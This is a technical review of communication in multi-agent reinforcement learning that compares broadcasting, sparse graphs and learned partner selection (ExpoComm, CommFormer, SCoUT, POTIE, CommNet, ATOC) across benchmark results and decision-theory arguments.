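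The comparison included agents that did not communicate, agents that used TarMAC's attention on their nearest neighbours, and CommFormer, which learns its communication graph. A control kept ExpoComm's memory and loss but replaced its exponential graph with a random one. Each communicating method was tested with either one peer or about log₂ N peers per agent.

ExpoComm did best overall, and its one-peer version led in most scenarios even though it used the fewest links. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of the infrastructure results over five runs. A score of 25 means costs were 25 per cent lower than under an expert's rule-based policy, and a negative score means they were higher.

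| Task and team size | No messages | Random, 1 peer | Random, 6–7 peers | ExpoComm, 1 peer | ExpoComm, 6–7 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, 50 | 26 ± 3 | 25 ± 4 | 27 ± 2 | 27 ± 2 | 28 ± 3 |
| Correlated, 50 | 25 ± 4 | 35 ± 10 | 35 ± 5 | 44 ± 6 | 40 ± 3 |
| Wind farm, 50 | 62 ± 3 | 63 ± 3 | 62 ± 5 | 65 ± 0.3 | 65 ± 0.5 |
| Uncorrelated, 100 | 13 ± 7 | 22 ± 6 | 18 ± 13 | 27 ± 13 | 28 ± 6 |
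| Correlated, 100 | −40 ± 96 | −65 ± 65 | 10 ± 32 | 19 ± 24 | 17 ± 23 |
| Wind farm, 100 | 66 ± 0.5 | 67 ± 0.5 | 66 ± 0.9 | 65 ± 1.3 | 66 ± 0.4 |

Messages clearly helped on the correlated task with 50 agents and on the uncorrelated task with 100. On the wind farm they made almost no difference. The result on the correlated task with 100 agents is the hardest to interpret. ExpoComm's one-peer team beat the silent team by 59 points, but the silent team's results varied so much between runs that the standard error of this gap is about 44 points.

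### The random-graph control

The random graph often scored close to the exponential one. The two were level on the wind farm, where a random graph got the highest score with 100 agents. They were nearly level on the uncorrelated task with 50 agents. On the correlated task with 50 agents, the exponential graph led by 9 points with one peer and by 5 with six, and each gap is just under twice its standard error.

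The exponential pattern had its largest advantage on the correlated task with 100 agents and one peer each, where it scored 19 and the random graph scored −65. With seven peers, the gap was only 7 points, far less than the variation between runs. The exact pattern may therefore matter when links are very scarce. Otherwise, much of ExpoComm's gain probably comes from the memory and the auxiliary loss.

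Random graphs also spread information quickly, so the closeness is not surprising. Suppose each agent hears from one teammate per step, chosen at random each time. An uninformed agent stays uninformed only if that teammate is also uninformed, so the uninformed share of the team is roughly squared at each step. In a team of 100, it starts at 99 per cent, falls to about 28 per cent after seven steps, and is below 1 per cent after nine. The exponential graph informs everyone in seven steps and spreads the work evenly, whereas a random graph that fixes how many messages each agent receives may still require some agents to send far more than others.

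Both kinds of graph also did well in zero-shot transfer to larger teams on Battle. Li and colleagues credit the auxiliary loss, which both kinds of team used. Neither rule depends on the number of agents, which is another advantage.

### Looking for a better network

Powers of two are convenient, but other distances may work better. Luo and Shao (2026), in *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies*, used reinforcement learning to search for better ones. They simulated 1,024 agents with 14 neighbours each, at seven distances in both directions around the circle, and gave each transmission a 75 per cent chance of success. News reached 90 per cent of the team in about 18 rounds on their optimised graph, compared with 33 on the powers-of-two graph.

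The limit of 14 neighbours probably put the network with power-of-two distances at a disadvantage. A team of 1,024 needs ten distances, from 1 to 512. If the researchers kept only the first seven, the longest jump was 64, and an agent on the opposite side of the circle was eight jumps away. The broadcast result is also hard to interpret, because the simulated team failed to inform everyone within 120 rounds, while a fully connected team with these success rates should need about two. Luo and Shao tested only how messages spread and gave the agents no task to learn.

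### CommFormer, a learned network

Agents can also learn a fixed network from experience. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this with CommFormer, which keeps a table of learned scores, one for each sender-receiver pair.

1. Each agent links to the k teammates with the highest scores in its row. During training, random noise on the scores lets the algorithm try different links.
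2. Agents send their observations and chosen actions over these links, and receivers weight them by attention.
3. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the agents' networks while the table stays fixed, and the other adjusts the table on separate experience.
4. After training, the links stay the same for the whole task.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 14 StarCraft II battles, with up to 27 units on the team, and set k to 40 per cent of the team in most tests. They compared it with a version in which every agent hears every other. Their results contradict the warning about large teams that they repeat from Jiang and Lu. The fully connected version matched the sparse one in ten battles and beat it in four. In the largest battle, 27 units against 30, it won every game, while the sparse version won 96.9 per cent and the best team without messages won 93.1 per cent. Adding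 links helped most in the larger teams.

These results count against sparse networks, at least up to 27 agents. A sparse network reduced traffic but performed slightly worse, and there was no sign that the extra messages did harm. However, the fully connected team used attention, so the results don't show that taking a plain mean of the messages would also work.

Hu and colleagues also found that results varied widely from one fixed random graph to another. Li and colleagues' random graphs did better, perhaps because ExpoComm's memory and loss make the choice of links matter less. Their graphs may also have changed from step to step, so that no agent kept the same poor partners. A later version of Hu and colleagues' method, in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), lets each agent decide at each step whether to receive messages and performs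 about as well as the original in most scenarios.

CommFormer's table of scores works for only one team size, because each score belongs to a particular pair of agents. An agent added later has no row in the table, and going from 20 agents to 100 multiplies the number of possible links by about 26.

### SCoUT against ExpoComm in Battle

The strongest evidence for choosing partners over covering everyone comes from *SCoUT*, whose agents learn to send each message to a single teammate. Its researchers trained every method from scratch at each size for 4 million steps. The table shows the percentage of opponents eliminated within 200 steps:

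| Agents per side | 20 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 95 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| ExpoComm, changing peers | 11 | 94 | 72 | 75 |
| ExpoComm, fixed peers | 3 | 1 | 57 | 36 |
| No messages | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| CommFormer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team wins if it has more agents left at the end. SCoUT won every game at every size. ExpoComm with changing peers won none at 20 a side and about 95 per cent at the larger sizes, so with 100 a side the two differ much less in games won than in opponents eliminated. At that size, SCoUT took 31 steps on average to eliminate half the opponents, while ExpoComm took about 101.

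The researchers tested every team against the same opponent rather than against each other. They had trained that opponent with independent Q-learning, where each agent learns from its own observations and sends no messages. The "no messages" team used the same algorithm in a symmetrical game, so a well-trained version should win about half the time. It won no games at any team size, which suggests that 4 million steps of training from scratch were not enough for this algorithm. ExpoComm's published version uses the same algorithm in Battle, while SCoUT uses PPO, a newer policy gradient method. That difference may explain part of SCoUT's lead.

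ExpoComm's failure with 20 agents a side is also odd, because the method is supposed to struggle with size, yet it improved as the team grew. Map size may explain part of the failure. Li and colleagues' experiments put 20 agents a side on a map of 45 by 45 cells, while SCoUT's used one of 25 by 25, which is about three times as crowded. Fighting at close quarters leaves little time for messages to pass from agent to agent.

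The zeros for CommFormer are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers stopped its training after six days, about four times SCoUT's training time, when it had completed roughly half the planned steps at 81 a side and 35 per cent at 100. The early stop doesn't explain its failure in the smaller battles, but CommFormer wins with 27 units in StarCraft, so its failure to eliminate anyone with 20 in Battle may mean it was poorly matched to the task or its settings.

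The results on the Pursuit task are more even. ExpoComm caught between 58 and 86 per cent of the evaders, depending on team size, and SCoUT caught between 88 and 94 per cent. However, ExpoComm beat the version of SCoUT without counterfactual credit at all five team sizes, catching 69 per cent against 58 with 100 pursuers and 58 per cent against 18 with 40. Learning to choose partners did better than a fixed rule only when the training signal was good enough to teach the choice.

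The conference version's abstract limits *SCoUT*'s claims to "homogeneous gridworld benchmarks", meaning grid worlds where all agents are of the same kind.

Neither study's main comparison includes a team in which every agent broadcasts to every other, so neither comparison directly tests whether broadcasting fails. *SCoUT* has no such team in its appendices either, but Li and colleagues report one in an appendix, a CommNet team in which a central proxy averages the messages. With 100 agents, it did worse than the silent team on all three infrastructure tasks but about as well as ExpoComm in Adversarial Pursuit, where Li and colleagues suggest that a global view matters more.

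### Which tasks suit which approach

Choosing partners suits tasks where the useful information is nearby and goes out of date quickly. In Pursuit, up to four agents have to surround one evader. In a team of 100, the chance that an agent's static exponential graph links it directly to a given one of the other three is only 7 in 99. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) concludes that nearby agents are often more relevant than distant ones, whose observations can add irrelevant context. That conclusion rests on fairly small teams, since none of the 11 methods whose test sizes the survey lists ran with more than 60 agents.

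In Battle, spreading information to the whole team seems to add little beyond local averages. In *Pool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), 80 agents fought 100 on a map divided into 8 by 8 regions. Each agent left its estimates of the value of each action in its region, much as ants leave scent trails, and read a fading average of what agents had left in the three-by-three block of regions around it. These agents scored 148.5, against 128.7 for agents without messages, and did about as well as agents that could see everyone's position on the map.

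Restricting messages to neighbours does not guarantee success. DGN, which uses attention over nearby agents, scored 111.2 in the same battle, below the agents without messages. On a similar map with obstacles, DGN outscored those agents 55.9 to 43.7. Cao and colleagues attribute DGN's low score in the first battle to slow learning in large teams and overfitting to the opponent's strategy.

Spreading information to the whole team suits tasks where information from any agent may matter and stays true long enough to reach the others. The correlated infrastructure task is the best example, because its components wear out slowly, an inspection anywhere is informative, and the simulator gives the agents no map positions, so they cannot pick their nearest neighbours. A fixed rule for passing messages also makes sense when the team's size changes during use, or when a shared reward makes it hard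 to learn who needs which message.

Some designs combine the two approaches. LSC, one of the systems in Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues' survey, elects local leaders. Ordinary agents report to leaders within range, the leaders exchange summaries, and each leader sends the result back to its group. Local information therefore travels one step and distant information a few more, but the team depends on its leaders.

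Deng and colleagues keep the exponential graph but let agents choose among its links. In a team of 100, their method, SOPS, scores 700 possible links at each step instead of 9,900 and uses only those with a positive score. They report higher rewards and faster learning than earlier methods, including in teams larger than those used in training. However, the score depends on both agents' hidden states, so if the agents ran on separate machines, they would need information from a teammate before they could choose a link, as with the belief gate.

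## The case that broadcasting is sound

Attention, gates and sparse networks all limit or reweight the messages an agent receives from its teammates. If communication had no overhead and agents reasoned perfectly, they would need none of these, because a team that broadcast everything would do at least as well as any more selective team. Defenders of broadcasting therefore blame its failures on how the agents learned, and they can point to experiments in which teams did well with every agent receiving every other agent's messages.

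### Free messages make a team into one decision-maker

The 2002 result that Amato cites comes from Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. It depends on these conditions:

- All the agents share one reward.
- They all know the same model of the task and each other's policies.
- Messages cost nothing, and an agent can put its whole observation into one.
- Messages arrive instantly and without errors.
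- Every agent remembers everything it has observed and received.

Under these conditions, no team does better than one whose agents send their true observations at every step and then act as well as possible on what they know. The proof compares this team with any other team, whose agents may stay silent, send only part of what they see, or lie. Each broadcasting agent has a complete record of everyone's observations, so it can work out what every member of the other team would have known, sent and done. The broadcasting agents can therefore copy the other team exactly and earn the same reward, and they may do better.

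Since all the agents hold the same record, the team is equivalent to a single decision-maker that receives every observation and chooses every action, which makes planning easier. Without free messages, finding the best policies is NEXP-complete, so it takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. With free messages it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier, and it takes only polynomial time if the observations together reveal the full state. But that time is polynomial in the size of the problem's description, which lists every combination of the agents' actions and so grows exponentially with the number of agents.

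*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a move sometimes fails. Suppose the robots start at opposite ends of a corridor of five cells and each move succeeds half the time. Without messages, they can agree beforehand to go to the middle cell and wait there, which takes about 5.0 steps on average. If they broadcast their positions, a robot that reaches the middle can keep going towards a partner that is stuck, and the average falls to about 4.7. The robots could ignore the messages and keep to the original plan, so messages can't worsen the best result available to them.

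Goldman and Zilberstein also proved that if every message costs the same and the agents' observations together reveal the state, no language works better than sending the raw observations. They warn that real messages usually have a cost, such as bandwidth, the computation needed to produce them, or the risk that rivals will overhear. Once messages have a cost, planning when to send them is, in the worst case, as hard as planning without messages.

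### Extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

The imitation argument has an older version for individuals. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

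Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out what the proof requires. The agent must choose the action with the highest expected value and update its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability. The evidence must cost no money, time or opportunity, and looking at it must not affect the events that determine whether an action succeeds. The proof then comes down to one inequality:

Σ_p max_a Σ_h P(h and p) × u(a, h) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h P(h and p) × u(a, h)

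Here p is a possible observation, h a possible situation, a an action, and u(a, h) the value of a in h. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could pick the same action for every observation.

Suppose car A is waiting at a junction, and car B is in its way 30 per cent of the time. Driving into B costs 10 points and braking costs 1. Without messages, going costs 3 points on average, so A brakes and loses 1. The effect of a message depends on its content:

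- If B sends its exact position, A brakes only when it has to and loses 0.3 points on average.
- If B's report is wrong 20 per cent of the time, A still does best to follow it and loses 0.98.
- If the message comes from a car at the far end of the map, A's estimate of where B is doesn't change. A brakes and loses 1, the same as without messages.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* ranks sources of information. One source is at least as informative as another if a decision-maker who has it can achieve every result the other would allow, in any decision. By this standard, a full set of separate messages ranks at least as high as their mean, because the receiver can compute the mean itself. The mean ranks at least as high as silence, because the receiver can ignore it. Attention, gates and temporary groups select from what a full broadcast contains, so an ideal receiver could make the same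 selection on its own.

Good's result has exceptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point to 60 positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position either way. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so it would be better not to look. This can occur because the person doesn't know exactly what evidence the glance gave. *Can free evidence be bad?* describes another exception, for agents whose beliefs are imprecise.

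A message between learning agents is an exact list of numbers, so the clock's problem doesn't arise when the message arrives. But neural networks break the condition about reasoning, since training does not force them to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem also requires a shared reward, so it doesn't cover Singh and colleagues' traffic test, where each car had its own reward and could have used what it heard to get ahead of the others.

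### What the theorems imply when broadcasting fails

In a simulator where messages are free, instant and exact, broadcasting can't make a team's best possible result worse. If a broadcasting team does worse than the same agents without messages, the agents must have learned badly, had networks that were too small, or stopped training too soon.

CommNet agents would act like silent agents if the weights on the incoming mean were all zero, and this would not require a larger network. So when a CommNet team does worse than a silent one, the cause is training rather than lack of capacity. Lack of capacity can still explain why the team falls short of the ideal decision-maker.

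For a team of twenty agents with five actions each, the ideal decision-maker has to choose among 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, joint actions. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need about 26 hours to choose a single move for the team. Observations multiply in the same way, so if each agent can make ten different observations, the team can make 10²⁰ joint observations.

Learning algorithms avoid this search by letting each agent choose its own action, which leaves 100 options to score instead of 9.5 × 10¹³. But the separate choices may not fit together. When two cars reach a crossing, A going while B waits is as good as B going while A waits, so cars with identical information can still crash, or both stop, unless training has given them a convention about who goes first. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem concerns the best policies a team could have, whereas learning agents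 have to find theirs by trial and error.

### A counting game in which averaging beat attention

In a counting game from Vanneste and colleagues, each agent holds one of two labels and counts the teammates with the same label. The results show how far trained agents can fall short of what their messages allow. The agents used CommNet's design, with one round of communication and messages of 16 numbers, and the researchers trained each version five times. Each agent earned a point for its own correct answer, regardless of its teammates' answers, so the noise of a shared reward can't explain the results.

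The table gives the share of correct answers when the labels came from a pool of three. The second column is the calculated share an agent would get right by always giving the most likely count, assuming each teammate has an even chance of holding the same label.

| Team size | Same answer every time | Trained without messages | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 37.9% | 100% | 100% |
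| 8 | 27.3% | 14.9% | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 19.6% | 7.3% | 56.4% | 49.2% |
| 24 | 16.1% | 6.5% | 38.1% | 36.3% |

Averaging beat attention in every team larger than three, but the gaps were small compared with the variation in the results. With eight agents, the standard deviations were 14 and 18 points. The difference was clearer with three agents and a larger pool of labels. With 16 labels, averaging was still right 99.9 per cent of the time and attention 94.1 per cent, and the gap widened with 24.

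Vanneste and colleagues had expected averaging to lose information, so they were surprised when it did better than attention. Attention has more parameters to learn, and it trained more slowly in all their experiments. A mean is also well suited to counting. Softmax weights add up to 1, so an agent that attends only to matching labels gets the same merged vector from one match as from ten. To count the matches, it has to spread its weights over all the messages, which brings it closer to a plain mean. Attention can imitate averaging by giving every message the same score, but it still did worse in these runs. This weakens the sceptics' case a little, because it shows that agents don't always learn to do what their network allows.

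A perfect solution exists at every team size in the table. A message has 16 positions, so each of the three labels can have its own position, where the sender writes a 1. In a team of 24, the merged vector might start with 10/23, 13/23 and 0. An agent with the first label multiplies the first entry by 23 and answers 10. The network in the experiment is big enough to do this. Its middle layer can block the entries for the other two labels and pass on the count, x. The output layer can then give each possible answer k the score k·x − k²/2, which is highest when k equals x.

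Agents in the larger teams didn't learn this solution. The silent agents didn't even learn to give one fixed answer, which would have more than doubled their score in a team of 24. In the smallest team, the likely reason is a training bonus that encourages agents to vary their answers, but the researchers had cut this bonus to almost nothing for teams of 16 and 24. The drop in the table therefore seems to come mostly from difficulty in learning. One reason may be that an untrained agent guesses right about once in 24 tries in a team of 24, versus once in three in the smallest team, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from.

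### Why the learned code survives averaging

When there are more labels than positions in the message, agents need a more compact code. In the smaller version of the game, with eight labels, they learned a code that uses two numbers to place the labels along a curve.

The mean of two messages is the midpoint between them. If a curve of this kind always bends the same way, no two pairs of points on it share a midpoint, so each pair of labels has its own mean. The fitted exponential and logarithmic functions give such a curve. The learned code came closest to failing where the messages lie almost on a straight line. The messages were (2.03, 1.91) for label 0, (1.93, 3.72) for label 6 and (2.16, 0.00) for label 7, so a 6 and a 7 have nearly the same mean as two 0s. A receiver that holds label 6 could mistake one match for none.

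This guarantee covers only pairs of messages. For example, if each message consists of a number and its square, the messages for 0, 4 and 5 have the same mean as those for 1, 2 and 6. A theorem by Wagstaff and colleagues implies that larger teams generally need longer messages.

Supporters of the irrelevance account can fairly reply that the game tests only how well agents merge useful messages, since every label affects the count. A more direct test would keep the number of answers fixed and add agents whose labels don't affect the count.

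### All-to-all attention in battles of up to 27 units

Recent designs in which every agent hears every other have done well on harder tasks. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *MACTAS*, use a Transformer encoder, a type of network built from layers of attention, as the communication channel. It works as follows:

1. Each agent's own recurrent network turns its observations and past actions into a hidden state.
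2. All the hidden states go into the Transformer, where every agent attends to every other. The design has no gates and no communication graph.
3. The Transformer returns a list of numbers for each agent, which the agent adds to its hidden state.
4. The agent estimates the value of each of its actions from the result and picks the best one.

During training, a method such as QMIX combines the agents' values into one value for the team. In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, so each agent's best action is also part of the best joint action, and the team doesn't have to search all the combinations of actions.

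The Transformer's output starts at exactly zero, so the agents start training as a silent team. Messages affect the team's behaviour only as training changes the weights. The theorems assume that agents can ignore messages, and this starting point makes that easy.

In a later version of the paper, which calls the design POTIE, Wojtala and colleagues compared it with QMIX without messages and with two other designs in which all pairs of agents can communicate. One is MASIA. The other is MAIC, in which each agent models its teammates and uses these models to adjust its value estimates. The table shows the percentage of games won in StarCraft battles, averaged over five runs:

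| Battle (team against enemy) | No messages | MAIC | MASIA | POTIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 8 | 18.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 84.8 |
| 8 against 9 | 56.2 | 66.4 | 17.1 | 85.6 |
| 10 against 12 | 69.6 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 87.4 |
| 27 against 30 | 71.5 | 87.1 | 95.4 | 82.4 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 42.1 | 61.1 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 30.1 | 31.9 | 25.9 | 40.6 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 33.9 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 49.1 |
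| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 34.8 |

In the largest battle, all three broadcasting designs beat the silent team by 11 to 24 points. Similarly, CommFormer's fully connected version won every game in a battle of the same size. In the Protoss and Zerg battles, which randomise the units and their starting positions, POTIE won about 30 to 45 per cent more games than the silent team at both sizes.

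In the battle of six against eight, POTIE won 84.8 per cent of games and MASIA won none, although both let every agent receive messages from every other. Team size can't account for that difference, which must come from how the two designs process messages or how they learn. The task also matters. In Hallway, three agents have to walk down corridors of different lengths and arrive at the same moment without seeing each other. MASIA succeeded every time, POTIE 96 per cent of the time and MAIC never, while the team that didn't communicate succeeded about 10 per cent of the time.

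These gains over silence may overstate the value of messages during play. Wojtala and colleagues also trained silent agents to copy the choices of a team that broadcasts. In the battle of eight against nine, the copies won 90.5 per cent of games, about as many as the broadcasting team, while silent agents trained in the usual way won 56.2 per cent. Broadcasting was useful in that battle mainly as a way to learn good tactics. In the larger Zerg battle, the copies won 27.9 per cent against the broadcasting team's 34.8, so hearing from teammates during the game probably helped there.

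The researchers also temporarily cut random links between agents. POTIE performed consistently with up to 60 per cent of links down, even though its training method did not account for lost links. Many of the links were evidently unnecessary in these battles, but the extra messages did no obvious harm when all the links worked.

### Costs and the limits on team size

Broadcasting can use less traffic than the number of pairs suggests. If the Transformer runs on a central computer, each agent sends its hidden state there and gets one reply, so a team of ten needs 20 transmissions per step. If the agents run the Transformer themselves, they have to exchange messages once per layer, or 270 messages for ten agents and three layers. POTIE's computing time also barely changed between five and ten agents. In the Zerg battles, a million training steps took it about 12.9 hours at both sizes, compared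 with 5.4 and 6.5 hours for QMIX without messages.

The number of attention scores still grows with the square of the team's size, and Wojtala and colleagues acknowledge that large systems may need a form of attention that takes less computation. *MAST* (2025) adds that agents trained with all-to-all attention in a small team may not transfer well to a larger one, and it limits attention to teammates within a set distance. *TMAC*, another Transformer design, lets agents exchange messages only with their neighbours because full communication may bring redundant information that interferes with learning.

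The good results for all-to-all attention come from teams of at most 27 agents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), a more recent all-to-all design, allows up to 30. It includes a switch that stops agents from attending to one another when they choose actions and leaves everything else the same. Comparing the two settings with 100 agents would directly test whether all-to-all messages still help at that size.

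## When does broadcasting do worse than silence?

When messages carry no penalty and arrive unaltered, a broadcasting team that does worse than the same agents without messages must have learned badly. Experiments have produced such teams. It is less clear that the cause is team size, the explanation implied by Jiang and Lu's warning.

Two studies provide most of the direct comparisons. Jiang and Lu tested ATOC, which uses temporary groups, against a silent team and two broadcasting designs, CommNet and BiCNet. Singh and colleagues tested IC3Net against CommNet and a silent team that trained on the same average reward as CommNet. Singh and colleagues' tasks included two in the video game StarCraft and the hunting game, in which predators with a narrow view look for a prey that stays still.

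| Task and measure | Agents | Silent | CommNet | BiCNet | ATOC or IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, landmarks occupied | 50 | 22% | 12% | 16% | 92% |
| The same, without further training | 100 | 25% | 17% | 9% | 89% |
| Ball pushing, normalised reward | 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| StarCraft search, games won | 10 | 18.0% | 9.2% | – | 64.2% |
| StarCraft search on a larger map | 10 | 1.0% | 2.1% | – | 17.0% |
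| StarCraft combat, games won | 10 | 51.8% | 88.0% | – | 87.4% |
| Hunt with separate gains, steps (fewer is better) | 3 | 16.4 | 9.1 | – | 8.9 |
| | 5 | 28.0 | 13.1 | – | 13.0 |
| | 10 | 77.4 | 76.5 | – | 52.4 |
| Hunt with joint gains, reward | 3 | 0.47 | 1.56 | – | 1.57 |
| | 5 | 3.78 | 6.94 | – | 6.85 |
| | 10 | 4.99 | 19.99 | – | 21.09 |

CommNet did clearly worse than silence in both navigation rows and in the row for StarCraft search on the smaller map. It did far better than silence in ball pushing, combat and most of the hunts.

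### Navigation with 50 and 100 agents

At every step of the navigation task, an agent loses points equal to its distance from the nearest landmark, plus one point if it collides with a teammate. Jiang and Lu trained each team for 3,000 episodes and then ran 30 test games.

CommNet and BiCNet agents collided more often than the silent agents (59 and 51 collisions, against 32), even though they were more cautious. They tended to gather around a landmark and watch what the others did. The silent agents were aggressive, and several often headed for the same landmark. ATOC's agents learned to give up a landmark when a teammate was more likely to reach it, and to look for a free one instead.

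CommNet's agents also stayed far from the landmarks. The silent team's average reward was −0.14, so its agents were on average no more than 0.14 from a landmark. CommNet's average reward was −0.60. ATOC lost only 0.04 in total with 13 collisions, so CommNet's 59 collisions should account for no more than about 0.18 of its loss. The remaining loss implies an average distance of at least 0.4, about three times the silent team's. An agent can see nearby landmarks and needs no message to approach one, so CommNet's agents hadn't learned the basic task. That is a more basic failure than choosing the wrong landmark, which noise from distant teammates might have caused.

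The comparison is also poorly controlled, because the silent team ran ATOC's network without the communication and so differed from CommNet in more than its messages. Jiang and Lu don't report how much the results varied between training runs. Which team does better can also depend on the measure. When Jiang and Lu switched off ATOC's messages without retraining, the agents still occupied 40 per cent of the landmarks, nearly twice the silent team's share, but earned a lower reward (−0.22 against −0.14) because they collided more.

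For the test with 100 agents, the researchers moved the trained teams into a world with twice as many agents and landmarks. The gap in occupied landmarks between CommNet and the silent team narrowed from 10 points to 8, and CommNet's collisions per agent fell from about 1.2 to 0.7. If size had caused the harm, CommNet should have fallen further behind. BiCNet did fall further behind, from 6 points to 16, but its recurrent network had never trained on a chain of agents that long.

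### Ball pushing with 50 agents

Jiang and Lu's second task kept the team at 50 agents and gave them all the same reward, which depended on how close a ball was to its target. The ball weighed 200 times as much as an agent, and the agents could steer it only by bumping into it. Each agent saw the ball and at most ten teammates.

Agents that did not communicate nearly all pushed the ball from the same side. When it overshot the target, they noticed late and switched sides together, so it moved back and forth. CommNet and BiCNet teams kept the ball steadier. ATOC's agents divided the work, with some pushing, some steering and some slowing the ball as it neared the target.

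This result shows that neither a large team nor a shared reward, two of the explanations for why broadcasting fails, is enough to make it worse than silence. Every CommNet agent averaged 49 messages, as in navigation, and every agent trained on a shared reward, which Singh and colleagues regard as the main obstacle. The team still beat silence by 0.21 on a scale where ATOC reached 0.95.

ATOC scored 0.86 in this task with its messages switched off, more than any other team. Jiang and Lu argue that communication made training more stable and that agents learned to anticipate their teammates. Silent copies of a broadcasting team did similarly well in StarCraft, so messages may be useful during training even when agents don't need them later.

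In the third task, 60 slow predators chased 20 faster prey. The silent team and BiCNet learned too erratically for the researchers to plot their progress. CommNet settled after about 2,500 episodes and ATOC after 1,000. The test has no score for CommNet against silence in the same game, but the 60 predators at least learned more steadily with CommNet's plain mean than in silence.

In November 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues still cited the 2018 study for the claim about information overload. The study's navigation result supports that claim, but its ball-pushing result, with the same number of agents, does not.

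### Ten agents that search and ten that fight

In Singh and colleagues' StarCraft search task, ten medics, which cannot attack, have 60 steps to find an enemy medic. Each of the ten loses 0.05 points per step until the enemy is in range, then gains 0.05 per step. In the combat task, ten marines start scattered over one half of the map and must find and kill three enemy zealots that start together in the other half.

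With ten agents, messages halved the success rate in the search task but raised it by 36 percentage points in combat. On the larger search map, CommNet did slightly better than the silent team, but both teams almost always failed.

Singh and colleagues saw CommNet agents in the hunting game meet at one point before exploring from there, which is slow. They suggest that silent agents explore faster because they have trouble finding each other and so spread out, just as people search a house faster by taking different rooms. In combat, staying together helps because the marines can concentrate their fire. A hand-written rule that sent every marine after the closest enemy, with the whole map in view, won 76.6 per cent of games.

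CommNet's averaging may encourage this bunching. If agents j and k hold hidden vectors h_j and h_k, the messages they receive differ by only

c_j − c_k = (h_k − h_j) / (N − 1)

The averages that two agents receive differ by half the difference between their own vectors in a team of three, a ninth in a team of ten, and one forty-ninth in a team of 50. Since all the agents run the same network, only their own observations and memories can make them act differently. The average would do harm here because it is so similar for everyone, whereas in the dilution model it is too noisy to be useful. The cautious agents that gathered around landmarks in the navigation task also fit this account.

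### Gathering and spreading out

Broadcasting tended to help when every agent could use the same information, such as the position of the ball or the enemy, and to hurt when the agents needed to spread out. The hunting game varies this condition through its rewards while keeping the agents and the grid the same. With separate gains, a predator that reaches the prey earns a fixed amount per step, however many others are there. Predators gain nothing by helping each other, so this setting is not fully cooperative. With joint gains, the amount rises with the number of predators on the prey, so they benefit from gathering. With ten predators, CommNet earned the same as silent agents under separate gains and four times as much under joint gains.

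The rule has exceptions. Messages helped CommNet's agents in the lever game, where five agents had to pull different levers. On the infrastructure tasks, where the agents don't move, Li and colleagues' CommNet team of 100 did worse than a team that sent no messages. Wittner's review found no communication method that was best for every problem.

The reward matters too. Singh and colleagues also trained teams with individual rewards in the StarCraft search, which gives four combinations:

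| StarCraft search, games won | Silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 18.0% | 9.2% |
| Individual rewards | 35.4% | 64.2% |

Messages lowered the success rate by 9 points under a shared reward and raised it by 29 points under individual rewards. The team with messages and individual rewards was IC3Net, whose gate could close, so its result is not a test of pure broadcasting. The hunting game tested broadcasting with the gate held open. With individual rewards, ten broadcasting predators needed 50.2 steps, while silent predators needed 75.0. With a shared reward, broadcasting saved only one step.

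These results favour the credit explanation in search tasks. Navigation is harder to explain this way, because CommNet failed there even though the agents collected individual rewards. However, CommNet's original design averages the team's rewards, and Jiang and Lu don't specify whether their version did the same. If it did, the shared reward could explain both failures.

### What else changes as the team grows

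Researchers have rarely changed team size alone. In the hunting game, the grid grew from 25 cells to 400 as the team grew from three predators to ten, and the time limit rose from 20 steps to 80. Each predator sees at most nine cells. Three predators could together see up to 21 of the 25 cells on the small grid, while ten could see at most 90 of the 400 on the large one. The silent team and CommNet both used nearly all of the 80 steps on the large grid, so their tie is weak evidence about whether messages help. The team sizes are also uncertain, because the paper's results list 3, 5 and 10 predators for these grids but its appendix lists 5, 10 and 20.

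Jiang and Lu's move from 50 agents to 100 raised density instead, because it doubled the number of agents and landmarks in the same space. The agents also had no training at the new size. In the counting game from Vanneste and colleagues, the number of possible answers grew with the team, and the researchers also changed the exploration bonus.

A fixed number of training episodes can bias a comparison in either direction. It may be too few for a harder task, but agents that share one network pool their experience, so a team of 100 collects ten times as much per episode as a team of ten.

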